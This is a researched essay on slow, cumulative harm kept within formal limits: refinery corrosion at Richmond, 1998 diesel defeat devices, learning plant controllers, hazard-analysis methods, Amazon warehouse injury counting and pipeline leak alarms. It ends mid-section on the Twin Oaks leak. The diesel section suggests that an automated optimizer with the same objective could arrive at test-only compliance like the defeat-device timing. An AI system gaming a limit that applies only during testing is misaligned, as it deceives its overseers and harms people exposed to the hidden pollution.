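Richmond is still a good example of a system that stays within its limits while the margin shrinks. Throughout the increase, the blended crude stayed below the sulfur limit in the unit's design. That limit applied to the oil entering the unit, but the damage depended on sulfur, temperature and the steel in each piece of pipe, so corrosion could speed up several times over without the crude exceeding the limit.

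#### What the inspections missed

By 2012, Chevron's inspectors regularly measured the pipe wall at 19 places on this section of piping, none of them on the piece that burst. Most of the older places were on elbows and other fittings, because turbulence usually wears steel away fastest there. But sulfidation corrosion also depends heavily on how much silicon the steel contains, and fittings generally contain more than the straight pipe of that period. According to the CSB, steel with less than 0.10% silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than steel with more. The piece that burst had 0.01% silicon, while the elbow beside it had 0.16%.

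An inspector had found the problem in 2002. Contractors were measuring the elbow, and a recent Chevron study of corrosion prompted the inspector to ask them to also measure the straight pipe about a foot to either side. The straight pipe had lost a third of its wall thickness. Managers praised the discovery as "a save", but nobody added the new spot to the regular inspections, so nobody measured it again.

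In the ten years before the fire, Chevron's own specialists made at least six recommendations to inspect the line more thoroughly or replace it with better steel. In 2007, managers replaced only the part downstream of the pumps. In 2011, inspection data suggested that the remaining pipe would reach its alert thickness of 0.14 inches before the next planned shutdown, in 2016. Chevron then lowered the alert thickness to 0.10 inches, relying on a calculation for one small part of the piping, and scheduled the replacement for 2016.

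This case counts against the claim that slow harm is especially hard to detect. One extra measurement revealed the thinning ten years before the fire, and Chevron's metallurgists understood the cause. The company's corrosion manual warned that changes in temperature or sulfur "can creep up over time and multiply corrosion rates".

The company also had an earlier failure to learn from. In 2002, a pipe at its Salt Lake City refinery failed after 30 years of regular monitoring that met industry standards. The part that failed had corroded five times as fast as the parts that inspectors were measuring. The temperature in that line had risen by more than 170 degrees Fahrenheit over the life of the unit, and for the last two years it was beyond the instrument's range, so nobody knew how hot the pipe was.

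After the Richmond fire, Chevron inspected the corresponding line at its El Segundo refinery, which has a nearly identical crude unit. The CSB reported that a sample from that line had lost up to 60% of its wall thickness. A search that begins only after an accident can still find slow harm elsewhere before it causes another one.

### The 1998 settlement over diesel engines

A limit on the right quantity can also fail if it applies fully only during testing. In the 1990s, heavy-duty diesel engines in the United States had to meet a limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and acid rain and can aggravate asthma. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked the engines with a 20-minute test.

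Injecting fuel earlier in a diesel engine makes combustion hotter and usually more efficient, but it also produces more NOx. Jääskeläinen and Khair's *HD Diesel Engine Technology* describes delaying injection as the most effective way to reduce NOx in that period, although the delay increased fuel use. It cites a National Research Council estimate from around 1980 that a NOx limit of 4 to 6 grams per horsepower-hour would increase fuel consumption by 2.5% to 12%. This forecast for future engines suggests why manufacturers would want earlier injection, but it doesn't show how much fuel they later saved.

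On October 22, 1998, seven manufacturers of heavy-duty diesel engines agreed to spend more than $1 billion to settle charges that they had used software to defeat emission controls. Together they held 95% of the American market for these engines. The government alleged that the software used different injection timing on the road from the timing that controlled NOx during the test (Federal Register, 1998). According to DieselNet, the engines switched on the highway to modes that saved fuel but produced more NOx.

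According to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), the manufacturers had sold about 1.3 million of these engines, which on the highway emitted up to three times the NOx limit. In 1998 alone the excess came to more than 1.3 million tons, or 6% of all NOx from cars, trucks and industry. *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Janet Reno* (Reno, 1998) gives the permitted amount for diesel engines as 2 million tons a year, so the excess equaled about 65% of that. Reno also put the excess at almost ten pounds for every person in the country. A driver or a neighbor could hardly have noticed a share of that size, let alone traced it to injection timing.

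The manufacturers denied wrongdoing and argued that EPA had known about and condoned their methods long before 1997, when the agency says it learned how widespread the problem was (Transport Topics, *House Panel Probes EPA's Actions*). A 2000 report for the House Commerce Committee called EPA "grossly negligent" for keeping a flawed test, and put the possible toll at up to 5,600 early deaths and $31 billion in health costs. Heavy Duty Trucking's *House Report Blasts EPA Over Truck Emissions* (2000) notes that a Republican chairman had requested the report, which appeared during a presidential election year. The estimates are therefore upper limits from a political dispute, and the committee's report did not settle whether the software was illegal.

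Regardless of who is to blame, the best engine timing on the highway is whatever saves the most fuel if the objective is fuel economy and the NOx limit applies only during the test. Engineers wrote these timing rules, but an optimizer with the same objective and limit could arrive at similar ones.

The harm was easy to detect once somebody measured it under the right conditions. The Department of Justice dates the discovery to a 1997 EPA test of one company's engine. By then, the industry had been selling such engines for years. The settlement extended the limit to the conditions in which trucks actually operate by requiring most of the manufacturers to pass an additional test at steady speeds and meet "not-to-exceed" limits in real-world driving.

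EPA's *Clean Air Act Prohibits "Defeat Devices" in Vehicles, Engines* (1998) describes a similar but smaller case from the same year, in which Ford designed an electronic control strategy to improve fuel economy in 60,000 vans. By EPA's account, the strategy raised NOx emissions well beyond the legal limits at highway speeds. When EPA notified Ford in March 1997, the company stopped selling the vans and began deactivating the strategy.

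Better tests can still miss some pollution. Since 2010, American trucks have used a catalyst to remove NOx from the exhaust. *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack* (Cooke, 2026), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, reports that emissions from the earlier trucks with this equipment were much higher than expected at low speeds near ports and warehouses, because the catalyst was too cold to work well. People living near a busy warehouse may therefore breathe more NOx than the highway figures suggest.

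### Learning controllers in working plants

Some plants now use controllers that learn by trial and error, often in a simulation first. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR used one to run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, and the plant adopted it for regular use the following year. In 2025, Yokogawa and Saudi Aramco announced that several such controllers were in use at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Google has used learning software to control the cooling of some of its data centers since 2018.

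Google's engineers described several safeguards when they introduced their system. Operators define a range of safe conditions, the software discards actions whose effects it can't predict confidently, and the building's ordinary control system checks each instruction before carrying it out. Operators can also take back control at any time. Safeguards like these can prevent a sudden failure, but they prevent slow damage only if someone has included a limit that restrains it.

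A short trial can't show whether a controller speeds up slow damage. At the faster of the two Richmond rates, a pipe would lose less than 0.05 millimeters in 35 days. The gauge in the earlier example can detect only losses of half a millimeter or more, so it would take about a year to detect even that unusually fast corrosion. Figures for energy savings or product quality wouldn't reveal the damage either, since the corroding pipe at Richmond kept delivering oil until the day it burst. A plant's owner would have to measure the same equipment at the same points for several years before and after installing the controller, and allow for other changes, such as different raw materials.

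### Methods for making the list

Engineers have several methods for finding hazards in advance. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software that uses machine learning, distinguishes forward analysis, which works from a possible fault to the harm it could cause, from backward analysis, which works from a harm to its possible causes. According to the chapter, no method can guarantee a complete list of hazards.

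#### Hazard and operability study

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through a plant one section at a time. They state what the designers intended for each section, then combine guide words such as "more", "less" and "no" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. For "more temperature" in a pipe, they list possible causes, consequences and safeguards, and recommend any changes. The consequences can include slow damage, because a higher temperature may speed up corrosion.

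A hazard analysis includes a harm only if someone taking part knows about it. Chevron's team analyzed the line that later burst and considered a leak or rupture, but did not list corrosion as a possible cause. Chevron employed specialists who had written industry papers on sulfidation corrosion, but they didn't take part. For the crude unit as a whole, the team listed safeguards such as effective maintenance and inspection without evaluating whether they worked.

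CSB urged Chevron to have qualified people review every way its equipment could deteriorate, as part of each hazard analysis. According to CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2017), the agency closed that recommendation in March 2017 after judging the company's action acceptable.

A HAZOP team can also miss slow change because it looks for departures from what the designers intended. At Richmond, the sulfur rose for 28 years but was never "more" than the design allowed. Teams can partly correct for this by asking whether a quantity is higher than it was when the plant was new, even if it is still within the limit.

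#### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents that can happen even when every component works as specified. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, including people and organizations, with the instructions each one gives and the information it gets back. For each instruction, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. Finally, they look for reasons the controller might do any of these things.

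An STPA diagram is suited to slow harm from automation because it can reveal missing information. When Chevron introduced a new crude, it reviewed the general effects on operations but didn't analyze sulfidation corrosion. A diagram would ideally show that the people choosing the crude got no information about the pipe wall. In a warehouse, it could show that the software setting the work rate receives scan counts but no reports of pain.

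STPA can't protect against a loss that nobody named at the start, and it doesn't supply the chemical or medical knowledge that analysts need. Analysts may also judge an instruction safe because following it once is safe. Following "Pick this item" once does no harm, but they have to ask what happens to a worker who follows it 4,000 times a day for a year.

#### Integrity operating windows

Integrity operating windows come from the refining industry and deal with slow damage directly. Corrosion specialists work out which conditions, such as temperature or acidity, affect each kind of deterioration, and set upper and lower limits for them. They also decide who has to respond, and how quickly, when a reading crosses a limit.

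Such a window could have made a difference at Richmond. In a recommendation after the 2002 measurement, the inspector gave 550 degrees Fahrenheit as the upper limit for carbon steel in that service, but parts of the line were running at about 650. An alarm set at 550 would have warned operators continuously, but they might have got used to it unless somebody had the duty to replace the steel or cool the line.

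A window covers conditions inside the process, so it can't reveal that one piece of pipe contains unusually little silicon. It also depends on working instruments, which Salt Lake City lacked for the two years before its failure. Two conditions can each be near the edge of their windows and together cause more damage than the specialists expected. Because the method is meant to protect equipment, it leaves out harm to workers' joints and to the air outside the site.

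#### Putting the list together

Each method covers some of the others' gaps, so a searcher can combine them. The searcher can start by listing the objective and every setting that people or software can change to improve it, then ask what wears out, accumulates or gets worse as each setting moves in the direction that improves the objective. The answers should come from people who see different parts of the system, such as maintenance crews, corrosion engineers, nurses and neighbors, because a controls engineer may know every temperature limit in the plant but not how the work can injure tendons.

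The next step is to write beside each harm the limit that restrains it, if there is one. Many harms will have none. Where a limit exists, whoever writes the list should check whether it applies to the harm itself or to something related, like the limit on sulfur in Chevron's crude. They should also check when and where it applies, since a limit that holds during a 20-minute test may not hold on the road. Each entry should include the original value of anything that could change slowly, so that later readers can compare against that value instead of last year's figure.

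The list will soon be too long to treat every entry equally. *Safety* describes the usual way to rank hazards, which is to multiply the likelihood of harm by its severity. Slow harms can rank too low if a team considers only one year of damage at a time, so teams should rate the total harm up to the next real opportunity to correct it. For example, steel thinning by 0.018 inches a year would lose about 0.09 inches over the five years between Chevron's 2011 and 2016 shutdowns, nearly as much as the 0.10-inch thickness that Chevron had chosen as its alert level.

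Someone also has to review the list when conditions change. Cheaper raw material, a hotter line and a higher quota are obvious reasons to do so, but a series of small changes can matter just as much. A simple rule is to review the list whenever a quantity has moved a set amount from its original value, however slowly. With a threshold of 20%, for example, the jump in sulfur at Richmond in 1999 would have triggered a review 13 years before the fire, even if nobody had noticed the gradual increase before it.

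## Choosing which injuries to count in robotic warehouses

How strain from repeated movement is counted can determine whether Amazon's warehouse robots look safe. Journalists, unions, economists and Amazon have all compared the company's robotic and traditional warehouses, using injury records that Amazon's own staff compiled. Some comparisons found more injuries in the robotic warehouses, some found fewer, and some found more of one kind but fewer of another.

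### What the robots changed

In a traditional warehouse, a picker walks to the goods, covering 10 to 20 miles a day on concrete floors, according to OnLabor, a blog about labor law. Amazon bought the robotics company Kiva in 2012 and began bringing the goods to the picker. A squat robot carries a tall set of shelves to a fixed workstation. The picker turns, takes out an item, scans it and puts it in a bin, and then the next shelves arrive. Other workers, called stowers, fill the shelves while standing at similar stations.

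Automation spares workers a lot of wear. An operations manager near Austin, Texas, told GeekWire about walking 20 miles a night as a picker in an older warehouse. Software at the Austin site also directs stowers to put light items on the high shelves and heavier ones within easier reach. But walking gave a picker's arms a rest. Kathleen Fagan, a physician who inspected Amazon warehouses for OSHA, told Reveal that muscles can't rest when someone repeats the same motion quickly without a break. Fortune (2025) calls automation a "mixed blessing" for these workers because it removed miles of walking but at times raised the targets for picking and stowing.

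Reveal reported a maximum of 400 items an hour with robots, up from about 100 without them. Workers later gave similar numbers to the US Senate's committee on health, education, labor and pensions (HELP). In the committee's report, *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), three workers at robotic sites reported a picking target of 350 items an hour and one reported 450. Targets for stowers ranged from 220 to 350. Amazon denies requiring specific speeds, but the committee notes that the company described "target performance expectations" in a letter to members of Congress.

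A picker who handles 100 items an hour has 36 seconds for each and spends much of that time walking. At 400 items an hour, the picker has nine seconds for each and spends them repeating the same few movements of the arms and back.

### Whether targets can ratchet upward

Managers may have chosen to keep raising the targets after the robots arrived, but a target that depends on other workers' performance could also rise without anyone deciding to raise it.

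The Senate committee reports that workers are often compared with one another. One packer's screen showed a rate of 262.54 boxes an hour and a rank of 8th out of 63. In some warehouses, workers can check their rank at kiosks every Thursday. One worker said managers push people who reach the target to beat their own best number.

Suppose ten pickers handle 250, 260, 270 and so on up to 340 items an hour, and every week a manager warns the slowest, who then speeds up to 5 items an hour more than the next slowest. In the first week the picker at 250 moves up to 265, which leaves the picker at 260 in last place. That picker moves up to 270 in the second week, and in the third the original slowest picker gets another warning and moves up to 275. The slowest rate is now 270, 8% higher than at the start, and the manager will still warn someone the next week. The average has risen by only about 1%,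 so a manager who watches the average would hardly notice. With a fixed target of 250, the manager would have warned nobody.

Injuries could strengthen the effect. If workers in pain slow down and then quit or move to lighter tasks, the average speed of those who remain goes up, and so does any target tied to it.

This is an inference from arithmetic, not a finding about Amazon. A warehouse can rank workers without warning whoever ranks lowest, and several things would slow a ratchet. The robots can deliver only so many shelves, workers who understand the rule may agree to hold back, and a warehouse that keeps losing its slowest people may run short of staff. The reported rates don't climb endlessly either. Reveal gave a maximum of 400 in 2020, and most of the workers who told the committee about picking in 2023 said 350.

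To test the idea, a researcher would need several years of weekly targets from the same warehouse and the number of workers who missed them. If the target rises while the share of workers who get warnings stays the same, that would fit a ratchet. Under a fixed target, that share should usually fall as workers gain experience.

### What the comparisons found

Reveal obtained weekly injury data from more than 150 Amazon warehouses for 2016 to 2019. Among warehouses that ship small and medium-sized items, it found that the rate of serious injuries, meaning those that led to days off or job restrictions, was more than 50% higher at sites with robots. A former senior safety manager told Reveal that Amazon's safety team saw the problem within a year or two of the robots' arrival.

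Reveal's comparison is simple and covers several years, but robotic and traditional warehouses may differ in other ways that could partly explain a gap between their averages. A newer building, for instance, may have less experienced workers or get more of the urgent orders.

*The Injury Machine*, published in April 2022 by the Strategic Organizing Center (SOC), used the figures Amazon filed with OSHA for 2021. It found 7.3 injuries per 100 workers at robotic sortable sites and 5.7 at the others, a difference of 28%. SOC is a coalition of labor unions, some of which were trying to organize Amazon's workers. These rates are for 2021, even when newer articles cite them.

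SOC calls 7.3 and 5.7 the rates of serious injury, which it defines as lost-time and restricted-duty injuries together. However, the categories in its chart add up to those figures only if they include milder recordable injuries. Without the milder injuries, the rates seem to be about 6.5 and 5.0, so the gap is about the same.

A bigger weakness is that SOC compared 55 robotic sites with only 14 others. Rates vary widely between warehouses. Amazon's site in DuPont, Washington, had 22 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, according to Reveal. If the rate at one of 14 equally large sites rose from 5.7 to 22, the group's average would rise to about 6.9 and most of the gap would disappear.

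The most careful comparison, *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), analyzed yearly records from more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. It counted an injury as severe if the worker missed work because of it. It found 40% fewer severe injuries with robots but 77% more non-severe ones, and attributed at least part of the increase to the faster pace of work.

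The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, George Mason University's summary of the study, reports that workers at robotic sites described the job as "not physically exhausting" but reported pick rates two to three times as high as elsewhere. People who post online aren't a random sample of workers, but their accounts fit the injury figures. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) covered the study in October 2026, but the study's data end in 2020, and Amazon has since changed both its robots and its injury policies.

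Amazon, however, told GeekWire that in 2022 its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries and 18% fewer lost-time injuries than its other sites. It did not give the number of sites in each group or the same comparison for earlier years. A change from 28% more injuries to 15% fewer in a single year is so large that SOC and Amazon may well have compared different groups of warehouses. For example, if Amazon included sites that ship bulky goods in the non-robotic group, the heavier lifting there would make the robotic sites look better.

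| Source | Years | Injuries counted | Robotic sites compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 2016–2019 | Lost-time and restricted-duty | More than 50% higher |
| Strategic Organizing Center | 2021 | Apparently all recordable | 28% higher |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Lost-time | 40% lower |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Injuries without missed work | 77% higher |
| Amazon, in GeekWire | 2022 | All recordable | 15% lower |
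| Amazon, in GeekWire | 2022 | Lost-time | 18% lower |

### How definitions change the answer

In the United States, an employer must record a work injury that leads to death, loss of consciousness, days away from work, restricted work, a transfer to another job, or medical treatment beyond first aid. To calculate the rate per 100 full-time workers, analysts multiply the number of injuries by 200,000 (the hours 100 people work in a year at 2,000 hours each) and divide by the total hours everyone worked.

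Most recordable injuries are either lost-time or restricted-duty. A strained shoulder is a lost-time injury if the picker stays home for a week, and a restricted-duty injury if the picker spends that week checking labels at a desk. Reveal and SOC classify both types as serious, but Burtch and colleagues classify restricted-duty injuries as non-severe.

Suppose a warehouse without robots has 3 lost-time and 3 restricted-duty injuries per 100 workers. If robots change these rates by the percentages Burtch and colleagues found, lost-time injuries fall by 40% to 1.8, and restricted-duty injuries rise by 77% to 5.3. The total rises by about 18%, from 6 to 7.1. Using the same log, a manager who counts only lost-time injuries could correctly report a great improvement, and a union that counts both types could correctly report that the robots had made things worse.

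The result depends on the initial mix of injuries. If the warehouse began with 5 lost-time injuries and 1 restricted-duty injury, the same percentages would give 3 and 1.8, and the total would fall by 20%. With these percentages, the total rises only if more than about a third of the initial injuries are restricted-duty.

Definitions can therefore explain why the studies point in different directions, but not all of Reveal's result. These percentages would produce a 50% higher total only if lost-time injuries made up less than a quarter of the total at sites without robots. Across Amazon, they made up 65% to 80% of the two categories combined between 2017 and 2019. The rest of Reveal's gap probably comes from other differences between the warehouses, or from how the researchers adjusted for them.

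#### The light-duty program

Amazon also changed how it divided injuries between the categories by introducing a program in 2018 that created more temporary jobs for injured workers. According to SOC, the safety director for the robotic warehouses wrote in an internal email that extending the program to all fulfillment centers could reduce lost-time injuries and compensation costs by 70%.

These are the rates per 100 full-time workers that follow from SOC's counts of injuries and workers at Amazon's warehouses, sorting centers and delivery stations in the United States:

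| Year | Lost-time | Restricted-duty | Other recordable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| 2018 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| 2019 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| 2020 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 2022 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

Between 2017 and 2024, the lost-time rate fell by 77%, but the restricted-duty rate tripled, offsetting nearly four-fifths of that drop. Some of this shift may reflect milder injuries, and light duty can be good for a recovering worker. Still, a company can reduce its lost-time rate just by assigning injured workers to light duty.

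The program may also have affected the comparison by Burtch and colleagues, since it began midway through their study period. If robotic sites adopted it earlier or more fully than other sites, some of the 40% fall in severe injuries would be due to the program rather than the robots. This is only a possibility, but it is worth checking because the email came from the director for robotic warehouses. SOC's chart for 2021, when the program was well established, seems to show that robotic sites had almost the same rate of lost-time injuries as other sites (1.6 per 100 workers compared with 1.5) but about 40% more restricted-duty injuries.

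"Non-severe" injuries aren't necessarily mild, either. SOC's counts for 2024 imply an average of about 52 days off or on lighter work per lost-time or restricted-duty injury at Amazon. Workers spent 89% of those days on lighter work, up from 29% in 2017.

### Injuries missing from the log

All of these comparisons leave out unrecorded injuries. First-aid cases stay off the log, so the decision to send a worker to an outside doctor can also determine whether the injury is counted.

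The Senate committee concluded that staff at Amazon's on-site clinics often delay referring workers to outside care and treat them on site instead, which reduces the number of injuries Amazon has to record. Strategic Organizing Center (2024) cites an OSHA investigation in Missouri that found many injured workers had visited the clinics 20 or more times without a referral. *Fighting for Safe Work* (2023), by the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, reports that OSHA found unrecorded injuries at an Amazon warehouse in Schodack, New York, including some that needed medical attention. Workers may also have reasons not to report injuries. The former head of the first aid clinic at Amazon's warehouse in DuPont, Washington, told Reveal that managers there offered workers pizza parties if they worked several shifts in a row without an injury.

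The committee's evidence has limits. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report under Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of Amazon, and relied heavily on nearly 500 workers who chose to come forward. Amazon supplied only 285 documents, almost half of them training materials for clinic staff. The staff list as a key finding that Amazon "deflates" its injury numbers, but in the headings of the detailed chapter they write only that the clinics' practices "may" lead to under-recording.

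SOC's later report adds that the committee found a stark difference between Amazon's internal count of all injuries and the number it reports to OSHA. This difference alone doesn't prove much, since an internal count that includes first-aid cases should be higher. An auditor would have to check how many cases in a sample of the unreported ones met the legal test.

Amazon denies that it hides injuries and called the committee's interim report misleading. In 2020, its senior vice president Jay Carney said that companies across the country underreport injuries, that Amazon used to do so too, and that it now reports "well above what's required by OSHA". If he is right, Amazon's rates look worse than those of competitors that underreport. But fuller reporting wouldn't explain a difference between Amazon's own robotic and traditional sites unless the two types of site recorded injuries differently.

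Under-recording could also distort that comparison. A clinic can treat a sore wrist with ice for weeks, which keeps the injury below the recording threshold, but a broken wrist needs more than ice. If robots lead to fewer fractures and more strains, a larger share of injuries at robotic sites would go unrecorded, and the harm there would be undercounted. This is an inference, and testing it would require the clinics' own records from both kinds of site.

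Surveys can reach people who never visit a clinic. The Star's *Amazon injuries more widespread than thought, study says* (2023) describes a University of Illinois Chicago survey in which 69% of the Amazon warehouse workers who responded had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion from the job. About a third had done so three or more times. These figures aren't comparable with a rate of six or seven recordable injuries per 100 workers, because exhaustion isn't an injury and workers in pain may be more likely to respond. But the injury log doesn't include workers who stay home with a sore back and don't say why.

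#### No column for strain

Strains are hard to count even when employers record them, because OSHA's log has no column for musculoskeletal disorders. Employers mark each case as an injury or as a type of illness, such as a skin disorder, a respiratory condition, poisoning or hearing loss. OSHA adopted such a column in 2001 but dropped it in 2003, before employers had to use it, and in 2011 withdrew a proposal to restore it.

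As a result, a back injured by months of bending can go in the same column as a finger cut on a box knife. SOC notes that illnesses account for less than 3% of Amazon's recorded cases, so nearly everything falls under "injury". Amazon signed a pledge to reduce musculoskeletal injuries by 2025, but outsiders can't tell from the yearly totals whether it did. For 2023 onward, OSHA also publishes details of individual cases, which a patient researcher can try to sort by type of injury.

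An internal Amazon report from 2019, which Reveal obtained, attributed 74% of the 2018 injuries among pickers and stowers at robotic warehouses to ergonomic problems such as repetition and bending. A regulator with that figure for every warehouse and year would learn much more about the robots than from the total injury rate.

### Which year and which warehouses to compare with

In March 2024, Amazon announced that its recordable injury rate had fallen by 30% over four years. The Senate committee agreed that the rate had fallen since 2019, but pointed out that 2019 was an unusually bad year, with a rate 24% higher than in 2017. From 2017 to 2023, the rate fell by only about 10%.

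The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver*, published in May 2025, starts from 2020 instead. That was the last full year before Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025, which makes it a sensible baseline for that promise. But 2020 was also unusual because Amazon suspended discipline for slow work during part of the pandemic, which an internal study called Project Soteria later linked to lower injury risk. The total rate in the table above was 33% lower in 2024 than in 2019, 19% lower than in 2017 and 9% lower than in 2020. The choice of starting year can make the same record look excellent or poor, so it is best to show all the years.

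Some of the improvement looks real. Injured workers spent about 450 days off work or on lighter duties per 100 full-time workers in 2017 and about 293 in 2024, a fall of 35%. Moving an injured worker from home to a desk doesn't change this combined total, but sending the worker back to normal duties too early would reduce it. In a 2021 SOC survey, 37% of the injured workers said managers had pressed them to return before they felt ready.

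The choice of comparison group matters just as much. For 2024, SOC found 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's warehouses and 3.0 at those of other companies. For all recordable injuries, Amazon's rate was 66% higher than theirs. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees. In 2023, the official average for those warehouses was 5.4 recordable injuries per 100 workers, compared with 4.8 for all warehouses. The committee calculated Amazon's rate that year as 6.54.

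When Amazon compares only huge warehouses, it is mostly comparing itself with itself, because it employs nearly 80% of the people who work in warehouses of that size. Only 40% of its own warehouses are that large. There is still a case for comparing warehouses of similar size, because work in a huge building may be different.

Comparing a company with an industry average that includes it can hide a large difference in injury rates. Suppose one company employs 80% of the workers in an industry and has 6 injuries per 100 workers, while its competitors have 3. The industry average is 5.4, so the company can truthfully say it is only 11% above average, although its workers get hurt twice as often as its competitors' workers. An analyst should therefore exclude the company from the average.

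### Counts that would show strain sooner

Injuries can reasonably be counted per item handled as well as per worker. If robots let each worker handle four times as many items, and injuries per worker rise by 28%, then injuries per item fall by about two-thirds. This matters to society because shipping the same number of goods would injure fewer people, even though each worker's own risk has gone up. A warehouse could publish both figures, but only the injury rate per hour worked can show whether the job itself is wearing people out.

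Whoever counts the injuries should separate pickers and stowers, who do the repetitive work, from everyone else. For each group, it would help to record the injured part of the body and to list first-aid visits, restricted-duty injuries and lost-time injuries separately, so that any movement of workers between these categories is visible. First-aid visits are especially useful because they may come weeks or months before an injury that the law requires employers to record. They are also easy to suppress, so an anonymous survey about pain is a good check on the number reported.

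Weekly injury counts can show peaks that yearly totals hide. In 2024, Amazon recorded 1,032 serious injuries in the week of its Prime Day sale, up from 770 the week before. Part of such a jump comes from extra staff and longer hours, but Reveal found that the *rate* of serious injuries in 2019 also peaked during the weeks of Prime Day and Cyber Monday. Burtch and colleagues found that sprains and strains rose more at robotic sites than at traditional ones during the busiest periods. Some of the injured workers may have been close to injury for months, but their injuries appeared in the same weeks as the extra work, so anyone who counts strains every week alongside the hours worked can detect part of this slow harm quickly.

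## Setting alarms that can detect small, steady losses

Counting injuries every week, or gallons every hour, helps only if someone can distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. An alarm does this by comparing a measurement with a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the alarm misses small losses, and if it is too low, there are so many false alarms that people learn to ignore them. Much of the same arithmetic applies to setting thresholds for pipeline leaks and warehouse injuries.

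### How a pipeline alarm works

Operators usually compare how much fuel enters a pipeline with how much leaves it. Suppose the meters record 100,000 gallons going in during an hour and 99,400 coming out. Fuel expands as it warms, so software converts both readings to the volume at a standard temperature. It then uses pressure and temperature readings along the line to estimate how much fuel the pipe itself holds, because a pipe holds slightly more at higher pressure. If the amount in the pipe rose by 400 gallons, 200 of the missing 600 gallons remain unexplained, or 0.2% of the flow. The software sounds an alarm if the unexplained loss exceeds a threshold.

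*Giant N.C. spill shows gaps in pipeline safety* (Soraghan, 2021) reports that the more sophisticated leak detection systems are generally thought to detect leaks as small as 1% of flow. The operator of the Dakota Access oil pipeline says its system can detect a leak of 0.75%, but even that came to 179,000 gallons a day on that line. At the time, federal rules set no minimum for the size of leak a system had to detect.

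Operators can't simply set the threshold at zero, because meters are imprecise and the software has to estimate the temperature between sensors. Even a sound pipeline seems to lose a little fuel in some hours and gain a little in others. If these errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5% of flow, hourly checks on the same line would give these results:

| Threshold | Leak that triggers half of the checks | False alarms per year |
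|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 gallons an hour | 1,390 |
| 1% | 1,000 gallons an hour | 199 |
| 1.5% | 1,500 gallons an hour | 12 |
| 2% | 2,000 gallons an hour | 0.3 |

A threshold of 0.5% would produce nearly four false alarms a day. Soraghan compares controllers who face that many to apartment residents who stop leaving when the fire alarm rings.

Averaging over a longer period is a better way to find small leaks. Random errors partly cancel, so the error in an average over 100 hours is a tenth of the error in one hour. But the smaller the leak, the longer it takes to detect and the more the line loses in the meantime. If the operator always sets the threshold at three standard deviations, a leak of 1,500 gallons an hour can trigger the alarm after one hour. A leak of 500 gallons an hour takes about nine hours, by which time the line has lost 4,500 gallons. A leak of 100 gallons an hour takes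 more than nine days and loses 22,500 gallons.

Averaging also can't remove a constant error. If the inlet meter always reads 0.1% too high, the line will seem to lose 0.1% of its fuel even when nothing is leaking. Operators can subtract the usual difference between the inlet and outlet readings, but if the line was already leaking when they measured that difference, they will subtract the leak too.

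### Who finds pipeline leaks

According to Soraghan, the federal regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), recorded more than 4,000 spills from oil and fuel pipelines between the start of 2010 and early 2021. Leak detection systems identified only about 7% of them. A 2012 study found that where such systems were in place, control-room technology flagged about 28% of leaks and systems that calculate the balance of flows detected about 20%. The 7% figure is lower partly because it includes pipelines without a detection system.

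People near a pipeline find far more spills than remote sensors do. Inside Climate News analyzed federal data from 2002 to July 2012 and found that company employees at the scene reported 62% of spills, members of the public reported 22%, and remote sensors detected 5%. For example, in March 2006 a BP worker at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska, smelled oil from a pipeline that had already lost more than 200,000 gallons through a small hole made by corrosion.

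These percentages count a tiny spill at a pump station the same as a very large one. Employees are likely to see small spills at stations where they work, and companies design flow-based alarms mainly for ruptures. A system could therefore detect most of the largest spills but only a few percent of the total. The figures still show that operators can't treat the absence of alarms as evidence that a line has no slow leak.

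### The Twin Oaks leak

Sunoco, a subsidiary of Energy Transfer, operates the Twin Oaks pipeline, which carries mostly jet fuel 105 miles from Aston, Pennsylvania, to Newark, New Jersey. In September 2023, Kristine Wojnovich, who lives near the line in Upper Makefield Township, noticed that her well water smelled like oil or gasoline. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a pipeline leak disrupted a quiet Bucks neighborhood*, she and her husband called Sunoco, which found no source and told them the likely cause was bacteria.

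PHMSA's *Notice of Proposed Safety Order* (2025) describes what Sunoco did after regulators forwarded a complaint from Walker Road that month. A technician probed the ground along the pipe with a gas detector, and a contractor tested the water from four wells. A crew dug up about 25 feet of pipe behind 121 Glenwood Drive and tested the soil. Sunoco also shut the line for four hours to see whether the pressure fell. None of these tests indicated a leak.

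Three more households complained in June, July and November 2024. Each time a technician brought a portable gas detector and found nothing, and in November Sunoco repeated the pressure test. It did not report these three complaints to PHMSA. On January 21, 2025, Pennsylvania's environmental agency told PHMSA that water from a well on Spencer Road contained kerosene, a major component of jet fuel. Ten days later, a crew dug up an old repair on the pipeline, again beside 121 Glenwood Drive, and found a slow drip.

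#### Why the tests found nothing

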